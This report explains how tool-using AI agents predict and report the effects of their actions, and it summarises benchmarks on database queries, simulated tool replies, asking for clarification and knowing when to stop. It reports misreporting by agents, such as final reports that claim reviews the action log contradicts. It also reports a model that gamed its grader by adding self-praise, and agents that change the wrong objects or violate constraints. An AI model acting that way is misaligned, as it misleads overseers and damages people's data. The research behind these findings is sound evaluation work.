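# How well tool-using AI agents predict and explain the consequences of their actions

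## What is an agent predicting when it plans an action?

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by operating other software. The model itself only generates text, so it acts by writing a structured request, or *tool call*, such as a shell command or a database query. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before choosing its next request. These agents edit code, update company databases and send messages, often without a person approving each step. Because a tool call can change things outside the conversation, it matters how accurately the agent anticipates the change and whether the people who gave it the task can believe its account of what it did.

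A manager at an online shop might instruct an agent to search the customer database and delete accounts that have been inactive for a year. The job may take only one line of code, but the agent could write that line without knowing what it will do to the shop's data.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts about the local environment, such as the current folder. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which may write out some reasoning and then produces either a tool call or a message to the user. If the model produces a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats,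 possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message and no further call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

In the shop, the first call might list the database's tables and columns, and the result would show that the accounts table records each customer's last login. Another call might count the accounts with no login in the past year, and the next would delete them. The database would return the number of deleted rows, say, 412. Finally, the agent would tell the manager that the inactive accounts are gone.

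Everything the model knows about this particular shop is in the prompt, apart from any general knowledge it has from training. The prompt has a maximum length, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. When making later decisions, the model may have only a condensed form of details from early replies. Bolin also points out that an agent's main output is often the change it makes on the machine, even though every turn ends with a message. The manager will probably read the message but never look at the database.

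### State and observation

The *state* of a system is everything that is true of it at a given moment. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, define it for a company's software as all the records in all the tables of the underlying database. An action is then a tool's name together with the values the agent fills in, and its effect is a transition from one state to the next:

next state = *T*(state, action)

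*T* stands for the system's own machinery, which includes the database engine and any rules and background jobs programmers have attached to it. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on predictive models of environments, describes software transitions as largely deterministic, with many branches for error codes, permission checks and edge cases. The same deletion on exactly the same database should therefore do the same thing each time. The agent has trouble predicting the result because it can see neither the full state nor *T*.

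The agent receives an *observation*, usually the tool's reply, rather than the full state. Gupta and colleagues write this as a response that depends on the action and the new state. It can be as little as a success message, an error code, or a record the agent asked for. Researchers call such an environment *partially observable*. Wider access would be of limited help, since a company database can have thousands of tables, far more than a prompt can hold.

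Gupta and colleagues illustrate unseen effects with an agent that assigns equipment to an employee. One hidden rule lowers the security clearance of anyone who holds more than three items, and another takes away items that the lowered clearance no longer covers. The agent receives a success message for each assignment and no sign that anything went wrong. Gupta and colleagues also define a fuller observation, which adds to the tool's reply an audit listing the table, column, old value and new value for every database change. Such audits are slow and costly to produce in many real companies, and reading them often requires special permission. They also show only what the rules did on this occasion, not the rules themselves.

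An agent that plans a call therefore relies on a belief about the state, based on the replies so far, and a guess at *T*. Either can be wrong. The agent might believe that the last-login column covers visits through the shop's mobile app when it covers only the website, or it might understand the columns correctly but not know about a rule that deletion triggers. A *world model* is anything that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and a proposed action. Some researchers train dedicated models for this, but an agent that reasons about a command before issuing it already relies on some sort of world model.

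### What the deletion would change

The agent would first have to predict which accounts its command will select. "Inactive" could mean no logins or no purchases, and the manager has not specified. Even a clear definition could select the wrong accounts. Suppose the shop uses MongoDB, a database that stores each customer as a document, and each document holds a list of login dates. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists MongoDB matching rules that a casual reader could get wrong. One is that a condition on a field also matches a list if any single item meets the condition. A filter for logins more than a year old would then select a customer who joined three years ago and logged in this morning. Comparisons also apply only within one data type, so if an earlier import saved some accounts' dates as text, the filter would miss those accounts and they would not be deleted.

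Deleting the accounts may also delete other records. In a relational database, which keeps its records in linked tables, each order points to the account that placed it. According to IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option*, the server by default blocks the deletion of a row that other tables refer to. If the designer of the tables chose cascading deletion, the server deletes the referring rows too, so the orders are deleted with the accounts. Supabase's *Cascade Deletes* describes other settings, which keep the orders but replace their link to the account with an empty or default value. The agent's command is the same in all these cases, and what happens to the orders depends on which setting the designer chose when creating the tables.

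The agent also has to predict whether a deletion is *irreversible*, meaning that neither the agent nor the manager can undo it. This depends on facts such as whether a recent backup exists and whether it includes the orders. Restoring an entire backup might also erase every order that came in after it was made. A reply of "412 rows deleted" doesn't show whether the orders can be recovered or what restoring them would erase.

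Researchers met versions of this difficulty long before language models, when they tried to reason about actions in formal logic. The *frame problem*, which dates from 1969, is how to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, these rules don't imply that it is still blue, because nothing in them excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Statements of what each action leaves unchanged can be added, but *M* actions and *N* properties would require almost *M* × *N* of them. Logicians have more or less solved this technical problem by formalising a default, the "common sense law of inertia", under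 which things stay as they were unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers took up the wider, still open question of how a reasoner could know that it has considered every consequence that matters. A robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard must update its record of where the cup is, but it can ignore the room temperature. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the robot may overlook it. An agent that considers only the accounts table, and assumes that the rest of the database is unchanged, could miss a consequence in the same way.

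Effects like the spoon's movement belong to the *ramification problem*, which is how to handle indirect effects that follow from general laws but are not listed in the action's description. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, gives the example of flipping a light switch, which puts out a lamp. Somebody then stumbles in the dark into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Writing all such effects into each action's description soon becomes infeasible. The description of a single switch that serves *n* circuits, each with its own further switch and bulb, would need 2^(*n*+1) separate laws.

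An agent also needs to know what causes what, because knowing how things depend on one another can leave the outcome of an action open. Suppose a light is on exactly when two switches are closed, and the second is already closed. Closing the first should turn on the light, but the rule would also hold if the second switch sprang open and the light stayed off. Similarly, an agent may know that every order in the shop's database must belong to an existing account without knowing whether deleting an account removes its orders or makes the server refuse the command.

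Thielscher also suggests that a single step should cover everything that happens until someone has the chance to intervene. For an agent, that chance normally comes with the tool's reply. A nightly job that cancels the subscriptions of missing customers would fall outside that step, because it would run hours later, perhaps after the agent has sent its closing message.

### The environment, success and the agent itself

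So far the prediction has been about the environment, specifically what a call will do to the data. Two other predictions often accompany it and are worth treating separately. These are whether the task will succeed and what the model itself will do.

The formal vocabulary already separates these kinds of prediction. Chu and colleagues treat the transition function and the observations as properties of the environment, and place the reward, which scores outcomes, and the policy, which chooses actions, outside the world model. In the shop example, "this command will also remove the customers' orders" is a claim about the environment, and inspecting the database settles it. "There is a 90 percent chance that I will complete this correctly" is a claim about success. It depends on who judges and by what standard, and it can turn out right for poor reasons, such as that deletions usually go through.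 "I will stop and ask if any of these accounts has an open order" is a claim about the agent's own conduct, tested by what the agent does when it meets such an account.

An agent may be good at one of these predictions and poor at the others. It could know the database thoroughly and still be wrong about whether it will stop to ask. Over a long task, however, the predictions depend on each other. After two calls the state is *T*(*T*(state, action 1), action 2), and the agent will choose action 2 in response to a reply it has not yet received. To predict the state of the shop's database after thirty calls, it has to predict its own later choices as well as the database's behaviour.

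### Plan, log and report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes three records of an agent's session. The *plan* is what the agent writes about its intentions before it acts, either in prose or through a task-list tool like the one built into Codex. The *action log* lists the tool calls the agent made. The *final report* is its closing message. The model writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software records the log as the calls happen, so the log can be used to check both.

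In the shop example, the agent's plan might be, "I'll find the accounts with no login for a year, review the list and delete them." The log shows three calls, which list the tables, count the matching accounts and delete them. The agent then reports, "I reviewed the inactive accounts and deleted 412 of them." No call read the list of accounts, so the claim to have reviewed it is an *overclaim*, a statement in the report that the log contradicts. If the report also said that no other data changed, the log would not be enough to check that claim, because it records the delete command but not the orders that the database removed in response. Somebody would have to compare the database before and after the deletion.

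Plans mostly name actions and leave their effects unstated. The plan "Delete the accounts" doesn't commit the agent to any view about what will happen to the accounts' orders. Anyone who wants the agent's forecast of the consequences has to ask for it.

Nothing in the basic loop holds the agent to its plan. The plan is text in the prompt, which the model reads along with everything else each time it chooses a tool call. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman described human plans in a similar way in *Plans and Situated Actions* (thesis 1985, book 1987), a study of people struggling with a photocopier whose computerised help system assumed that users act by carrying out plans. She argued that plans are a resource for action, but that they neither determine what people do nor adequately reconstruct it afterwards. A plan made in advance is vague because nobody can foresee the circumstances, and an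 account given in hindsight leaves out the improvising. Suchman compared a plan to a map, which can omit most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain.

Suchman maintained that the argument still held in the 2007 second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich observe that earlier planning systems produced no narrative that could be used to test it, while today's agents write down a plan, act, and then write down what they did. We can therefore measure how closely agents keep to their plans. The parallel with people is loose, though, because an agent's written plan feeds directly into the computation of its next call.

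### Why a correct result does not show foresight

The agent may delete exactly the right 412 accounts, and change nothing else, without having predicted that result. If these customers had no orders, an agent that never checked for orders would have produced the same outcome as one that did. A common way of testing agents does not distinguish between them. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes how the test suite τ-Bench counts a task as solved if the world ends in a state equivalent to a predefined target, whatever sequence of calls led there. This rule allows for the many tasks that have more than one acceptable solution, but the resulting score doesn't measure what the agent expected.

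Stricter scoring helps with the related problem of runs that reach the correct end state by violating procedure, which *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls "corrupt success". The paper's scoring scheme multiplies the success score by six others, four for procedural integrity and two for interaction quality, so a zero on any of them cancels the success. An agent that deleted the right accounts without an approval that shop policy required would fail. But an agent could obtain every approval without knowing what would happen to the orders.

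The loop also lets an agent succeed without foresight, by trying commands and reading the error messages until a command works. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), a study of coding agents, makes the related point that a correct result may come by a fragile or poorly grounded route. Trial and error is sensible for searching files, but when a deletion is a mistake, the agent finds out only after the rows are gone. An agent can also predict correctly and still fail. If it foresees the loss of the orders and stops to ask the manager, the accounts stay in place, and it would lose marks on a check of the final state.

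Chen and colleagues treat knowing what a query will affect as a separate ability from writing a valid query or reaching the right answer after running it. They argue that this ability matters most when running the query first is not an option, as with a destructive write or a code review in which the reviewer has only a sample of the data. A test of this ability has to record the agent's prediction before the call, because once the reply is in the prompt, the agent may describe the effect accurately just by paraphrasing what it has read.

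## Can a model say what a single tool call will do?

Researchers began testing this on web agents in 2024, and the models of the time did little better than chance. For *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) recorded people carrying out 100 tasks from WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing agents. Each question gave a model the current page, the action the person took and two candidates for the next page. One was the page that actually followed, and the other was the most similarly worded page from the same session. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right page 54.75% of the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was close to chance, and people did far better than the models.

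The questions could be harder than they sound. In one, the person clicks "Add to Wish List" on a shop's page for a fruit tea, and both possible answers are wish-list pages with almost the same links. A model that correctly expects the wish list to open still has to work out which version will appear.

Scores on this kind of question have since risen. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) built similar pairs from WebArena and OSWorld, a set of tasks on desktop computers. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 77%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86%. The two studies drew their questions from different sessions, which probably explains part of the rise. Better models can't explain all of it, because both studies tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

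A two-way choice also includes the right answer among the options, whereas an agent about to run a command has to produce the prediction itself. When Chae and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the next page in its own words, its description covered only 34% of the reference description's content. GPT-4o also graded this coverage, and Chae and colleagues had preferred the two-way format partly because researchers did not agree that models can grade such predictions.

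### Which documents will a query match?

Database queries allow a stricter test, because running a query on a server shows exactly which records it selects. Chen and colleagues built MongoBench, a set of 300 questions, for this purpose. Each question gives a model a small collection of MongoDB documents, about eight on average, and a filter, the part of a query that states the conditions a document must meet. The model has to list the ID of every matching document, and one missing or extra ID makes the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues got the correct answers by running each filter on a real MongoDB server. They repeated the runs on an older version of the server and got the same results.

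Every question combines three or four of ten documented rules that are easy to misread. Several concern null, the database's marker for an empty value. Suppose one document has the number 5 in a field called *f*, a second has null there, and a third has no such field. A filter for documents in which *f* is greater than null matches none of them. MongoDB compares only values of the same data type, so it never compares 5 with null. The second document's null is not greater than null, and the missing field in the third counts as null too. A model might answer that the first document matches, because the filter looks like a search for documents where *f* has a value.

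If the filter were "greater than or equal to null", it would match the second and third documents. An agent that wanted to delete the documents with a value would delete nothing if it used the first filter, and would delete the documents it meant to keep if it used the second.

GPT-5.5 answered 92.1% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 85.1%, DeepSeek's deepseek-reasoner 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.1%. Always answering "no documents" would have scored 14%. The ranking reflects reasoning effort as well as ability, since Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini at medium effort and could not adjust DeepSeek's. Most wrong answers were nearly right. Gemini classified 92% of individual documents correctly, so it typically misjudged one or two per failed question, though in a real deletion even those errors could affect someone's records.

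Accuracy depended more on the kind of rule than on the number of rules or documents. On questions that compared a value with null, Gemini scored 43% and deepseek-reasoner 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Accuracy did not fall as collections grew from five documents to twelve, and questions with four rules were no harder than those with three. Filters that match nothing were especially difficult. At least one model missed 93% of these, compared with 37% of the rest. This suggests that the models misunderstood particular rules and had less trouble keeping track of several things at once.

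Three of the models also wrote the questions, 100 each, from a list of topics that did not spell out the rules. Claude Opus 4.8 got 11% of its own questions wrong, GPT-5.5 10% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 31%. In each set, a model that had not written the questions scored best. A model can therefore write a valid query without knowing what the query will select. These rates probably overstate the problem for everyday work, because the instructions called for several awkward rules in every question and an ordinary query may involve none.

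Chen and colleagues also looked at the direction of the errors. A model *over-matches* when its answer includes all the right documents and some wrong ones, and *under-matches* when it leaves out some of the right ones and adds none. Suppose a command will delete 412 customer accounts. An agent that over-matches expects it to delete more, so it may hold back a harmless deletion or tell the manager that it erased a customer whose record is still there. An agent that under-matches might expect the command to delete 400 and go ahead without considering the other 12.

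Over-matching made up 82% of GPT-5.5's errors and 81% of Gemini's, but 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's errors were under-matches. Gemini made twice as many errors as Opus overall, but Opus was more likely to overlook a document that a deletion would remove. Based on the overall accuracy figures, Opus under-matched on roughly 9% of all the questions and Gemini on about 5%.

### Giving the model rules, or asking the database

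Chen and colleagues tried three remedies: giving the models a sheet with one line on each of the ten rules, telling them to judge every document separately before putting the answer together, and letting them run the filter on the server. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No help | Rule sheet | One document at a time | Running the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
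| GPT-5.5 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1 | 93.2 | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| deepseek-reasoner | 72.3 | 93.3 | 74.1 | 99.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1 | 95.3 | 72.2 | 92.1 |

The rule sheet raised the two weakest models' accuracy above 93% but did not help GPT-5.5. It helped most with comparisons to null, where accuracy across the models rose by 29 points. Accuracy rose by only 8 points on filters that reach inside a list of sub-documents, which suggests that models had trouble applying that rule even when given it. These gains are an upper bound because the sheet covered exactly the rules in the test, whereas an agent at work would have to find the relevant rules in the manual itself.

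Judging documents one at a time made little difference except for Claude Opus 4.8, which gained about four points. A small effect is expected if the models are misreading a rule, since a model can misread it the same way for each document.

Running the filter was the most reliable remedy. It is a search, so it changes nothing, and the server applies its own rules correctly. Gemini still got about 8% of the questions wrong. On 28% of the questions, no filter it ran passed a check for equivalence to the one in the question, and about 22 of its answers per run were wrong as a result. The check was conservative and may have flagged some harmless rewording, but some of the changes did alter what the filter matched. One filter tested "v.0", which in MongoDB means the first item in the list *v*. Gemini put an extra pair of quotation marks around the name, so the server looked for a field with that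 literal name. After eight calls, Gemini answered that nothing matched, but documents 1 and 2 did.

Chen and colleagues recommend running the original filter and passing on the server's output word for word, without letting the model reconcile it with its own prediction. Such a preview is a safeguard before a deletion only if the deletion uses the same filter. It lists only the documents that the filter selects, not anything else the system changes in response to the deletion.

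### Training a model to predict the reply

A filter's matches are a narrow kind of effect. For other tools, researchers usually test *next-observation prediction*, in which a model reads the session history and a proposed action, then writes the reply it expects from the tool.

Language models learn from ordinary text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to logs of agents at work. They formatted each log as a dialogue alternating the agent's actions with the environment's responses, and trained a model to predict each response from everything before it. To test the model, they gave it a real log ending in an action and counted its prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real response, including whether the task was now complete.

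Three of the five environments Li and colleagues used are simulated worlds with fixed rules: household chores in ALFWorld, school science experiments in SciWorld and text adventure games in TextWorld. The other two are more open-ended. WebShop is an imitation shopping site, and StableToolBench covers a wide variety of software tools. The researchers tested existing models with no examples and with three examples, and compared them with small models they had trained on tens of thousands of logs. The table gives exact-match percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest existing model in most of these tests, and for one of the trained models.

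| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

In the three structured worlds, a few examples helped a lot, presumably because they showed the wording of the environment's responses as well as its behavior. On WebShop, examples helped some models, but none got past about 66%. All the existing models scored zero on StableToolBench with or without examples. In the structured worlds, more training data helped little beyond about 20,000 logs, but accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising at 160,000.

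The model achieved its near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld after receiving a full description of the starting state, which can include things an agent would not see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The trained model therefore had all the relevant facts about an environment with fixed rules. In TextWorld, it lacked a complete starting description, and exact matching also penalizes correct predictions that are worded differently.

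Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole WebShop tasks inside the trained model, then replayed the same actions on the real site. GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded only 56% as often as its ordinary attempts, largely because the trained model lacked the facts to simulate search results accurately. When the simulation started with real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

The same division appears in shell commands. *ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) trained a very small model to guess a command's output so that an agent could start its next step while the command was still running. The guess matched the real output exactly in 66.4% of attempts. The rate was 80% for `cat`, which prints a file, because the agent had often written or read the file earlier in the session. It fell to 48.5% for Python programs and almost zero for `date`, which prints the current time.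 Allowing eight guesses instead of one raised the share of attempts with a match by only 2.6 percentage points, although many of the extra guesses were duplicates.

Replies to commands such as `mkdir`, which creates a folder and normally prints nothing, were also easy to predict. But a model can correctly predict an empty reply without knowing what the command will change on the disk. Accuracy at predicting replies can therefore overstate how well a model predicts what a command will change. Many of the most destructive shell commands also print nothing when they succeed.

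### Scoring predictions that cannot match exactly

Exact matching is of little use when the reply is a whole web page or contains a timestamp. One way around this is to have the model predict only the reply's structure, as the training method in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does for certain tool replies. For a customer lookup, the model would predict that the reply will contain an ID and a name, but not the actual ID or name.

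Another way to check a prediction is to have a language model grade it. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write out the next web page and had GPT-4o score whether it showed the correct effect of the action. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 71.3 out of 100, Gemini 3 Pro 70.3 and GPT-4o itself 59.5. Xiao and colleagues' own simulator, trained on more than a million browsing sessions, scored 71.0.

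That simulator tended to produce overly optimistic outcomes that favoured the agent's goal. This would be a serious fault in a model used to check an action in advance, since a simulated "order confirmed" page might reflect the agent's request more than the shop's likely response. The training data may have contributed, because Xiao and colleagues removed actions that produced no visible change and, for one group of tasks, kept only the successful sessions.

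*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* warns that models that grade predictions can give high scores to ones with no meaningful content. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a model that learned to exploit this while being rewarded for high scores. It began adding self-praise to its predictions, such as a remark that an operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. The team then added some checks run by ordinary code.

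Qwen-AgentWorld predicts the replies to an agent's actions in seven domains: software tools connected through a protocol called MCP, web search, the command-line terminal, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop computers. It was trained first on interaction logs and reference material from fields such as law and medicine, then on worked examples in which a model reasons about the likely reply before writing it. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded better predictions.

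To compare it with other models, the team collected 2,170 test cases from real agent sessions. The judge, GPT-5.2, saw the real reply next to the predicted one and graded the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Averaged and converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the overall scores were close:

- Qwen-AgentWorld (largest version): 58.7
- GPT-5.4: 58.3
- Claude Opus 4.6: 57.8
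- Claude Opus 4.8: 56.6
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 56.0
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 54.6

These scores are average grades, not percentages of correct predictions, and they can't be compared with the WebWorld scores because the judges and test cases differ. Scores varied much more between domains than between models. The best score was 70.1 for MCP tools and 68.5 for software engineering, but only 37.8 for web search, where the reply depends on what is on the web that day. All three judges tested rated factual accuracy the lowest of the five qualities.

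The grading rules also make the test easier than an agent's real problem. The judge requires an exact match for output that follows from the session, such as the result of a calculation, but accepts a plausible guess in the right format for anything that was already on the machine, including the contents of files the agent did not create. That is reasonable for a simulator, which has no information about which version of a program a particular computer has. But an agent that is about to overwrite a settings file needs accurate information about what the file contains.

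### General knowledge and local facts

Models predict an effect well from general knowledge when it works the same way everywhere. MongoDB treats null the same way on every server, so a model can learn this behavior in training or read it on a one-page sheet. In an example from the Qwen Team, an agent had to get mail for a discussion list through to the list software, but Postfix, a widely used mail server program, kept rejecting the address. Before training in next-observation prediction, the model expected that changing the routing settings would be enough. After the training, it correctly predicted that Postfix would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing settings.

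In that set of terminal tasks, the training raised the share of correct predictions in the model's own reasoning from 69.9% to 78.3%, counting only the steps where it made an explicit prediction. However, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found in two simulated worlds that better prediction does not by itself improve task success.

Documentation can fill some gaps. When Mei and colleagues asked models to write out the full procedure for a task in a particular application, 50 to 65% of the plans agreed with the reference procedure. When the models had tutorials retrieved for the task, agreement rose to 85 to 95%. The reference procedures also came from tutorials, so part of this gain may be accurate copying, but an agent is still better off copying the right procedure than inventing a plausible one.

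Other effects depend on facts about a particular system that general knowledge doesn't supply. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on nearly 500,000 logged runs of programs written for 17 machine-learning tasks. They then asked it to predict the output of 1,700 new programs for the same tasks. Its predictions agreed with the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had not seen the logs.

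The gap was widest for the accuracy score that a program reports at the end of its run. The trained model came within 5% of the true figure in 78.1% of cases and DeepSeek in 18.6%. A simple rule that predicted the usual result for each task, without using a model, did so in 55.2%. Much of the trained model's advantage here therefore seems to come from having learned the usual results for these tasks, which DeepSeek could not have worked out from the code.

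In the shop example from the previous section, an agent could use general knowledge to predict how the database will interpret its filter. It needs the shop's data and table settings to predict how many accounts it will delete and what will happen to their orders, but it can look these up with a harmless query before deleting anything. Hidden rules that run inside the database are harder to account for, because the agent may see nothing that prompts it to look for them.

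## What do agents do when they lack information they need?

An agent that lacks a fact can look it up, ask someone, guess, or decline to act. The right choice depends on where the fact can be found and how much harm a mistake would do. In the shop example, the agent could query the database to see whether customers with old login dates have placed recent orders through the mobile app. No query will show which meaning of "inactive" the manager had in mind, so the agent has to ask.

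Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the login column leaves out app visits, and that deleting active customers by mistake would cost the shop $10,000. Guessing then has an expected cost of $500. If *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the cost of finding out, a reliable check is worth making when

*c* < *p* × *L*

A query costs almost nothing and asking the manager might take $5 of their time, so both are worth it here. The agent should guess when it names the file that lists the accounts, because the manager can rename it in seconds. If nobody can supply the fact, the agent should weigh the expected loss against the benefit of finishing. Deleting the accounts might save only $50 in storage, so the agent should leave them alone and explain why.

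The agent has to estimate *p* itself, and models are often overconfident. The rule also assumes that the check gives a correct answer and does no harm, which is not always true.

### Guessing and asking

Coding agents often guess when an instruction is vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 kinds of routine operations work, such as deleting old code branches and rolling back releases. The study varied the wording of the instruction while keeping the system and the correct action the same. The agents changed the wrong object or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main reason they changed the wrong object.

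Ji and colleagues also varied whether the instruction involved a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would affect other people and could not be undone. The agents acted about equally often in both cases, although the larger *L* on a shared system should make an agent more willing to check. The overall error rates probably overstate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because most of the test's instructions were deliberately vague.

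The effect of missing information depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 tasks and ran five models, from the DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 families, in four harnesses. When the goal was unclear, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that fall reflects constraints that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so the agents had no way of knowing them.

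Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' questions would have helped if somebody had answered them. For each run in which the agent asked something, they substituted the same system's average result under full instructions. This recovered much of the unfinished work but removed few of the constraint violations. An agent may have no reason to ask about a missing prohibition, since it doesn't prevent the agent from finishing the way a missing goal can. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses, the software surrounding the model, than between models.

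In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested whether agents ask questions at the right times, using shopping and household tasks with details removed from half of them. A single confidence score can be low either because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore had each model score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request separately, and told it to ask when its uncertainty about the request reached 0.5.

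With these instructions, GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping requests, and 69% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 11% and 27%, and the second is worse than choosing at random. GPT-5.1 did much better on household tasks, at 48% and 94%. "Put a mug somewhere" obviously lacks a destination, but a request for a shirt can look complete without a colour. In most of the tests, the two scores led to better-timed questions than a single score did. Average task success dropped slightly with them, from 28.6% to 27.0%, and Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent had spent much of its reasoning debating whether the request was complete.

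An agent also has to ask a useful question. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They trained a small model with one reward for asking only when a query was ambiguous and another for questions whose answers made the correct reply more likely. It outperformed a larger model on three question-answering tests, none of which involved changing anything with tools. In the test suite *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a simulated human supplies a missing fact only if the agent's question directly targets it.

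Agents have less trouble when the user volunteers information. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated developer starts with incomplete instructions, then gradually reveals more while criticising the agent's work. The strongest coding models often recovered most of what the developer wanted. When they still failed, missing information was rarely the only cause, as they also introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Code in everyday use stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. The figures don't show whether it asks before the actions that matter most.

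### Recognising when not to act

Sometimes an agent should stop even though it could carry on. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do so, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software. The agent should complete one version of each task and stop in the other, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools. In one pair, the agent must confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where it should stop, the file is labelled 2024 but the registry lists 2025, so the agent should point out the conflict before writing anything.

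An agent can have eight kinds of reasons to stop. Five are apparent from the instruction or the list of tools: a missing detail, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, unusually high stakes, and tools that cannot do the job. It discovers the other three as it works: a tool that fails, conflicting evidence, and a new risk.

To score the runs, a program checked the action log for the action the agent should have avoided, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the final message declined the task or asked for clarification. If the task involved changing something, the agent had to pass both checks. A pair counted as correct only if the agent acted in one version and stopped in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses would score zero, and one that acts at random would average at most 25%.

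The table shows the percentage of pairs each model got right. The last column covers only the pairs in which the model completed the version where it should act, and gives the percentage in which it also stopped correctly.

| Model | Both versions right | Stopped correctly when able to do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5 | 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
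| GPT-5.5 | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| GLM-5 | 47.8 | 59.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 59.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 40.9 |

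The two leading models scored nearly the same but behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks it should have done and stopped in 65.4% of those it should not have done. Claude Opus 4.7 acted correctly in 76.5% and stopped in 79.0%, and was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting. Being good at the tasks did not make a model good at stopping, and a model that completed the version of a task it should do was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop in the version it should not.

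Models did best when their tools could not do the job, getting an average of 67% of pairs correct, and worst when the evidence conflicted, getting 28%. They often failed despite having the information they needed. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after it had appeared in a tool's output. Agents were no more likely to stop when the task involved changing something than when they only had to write a report, which fits Ji and colleagues' finding about high-stakes instructions.

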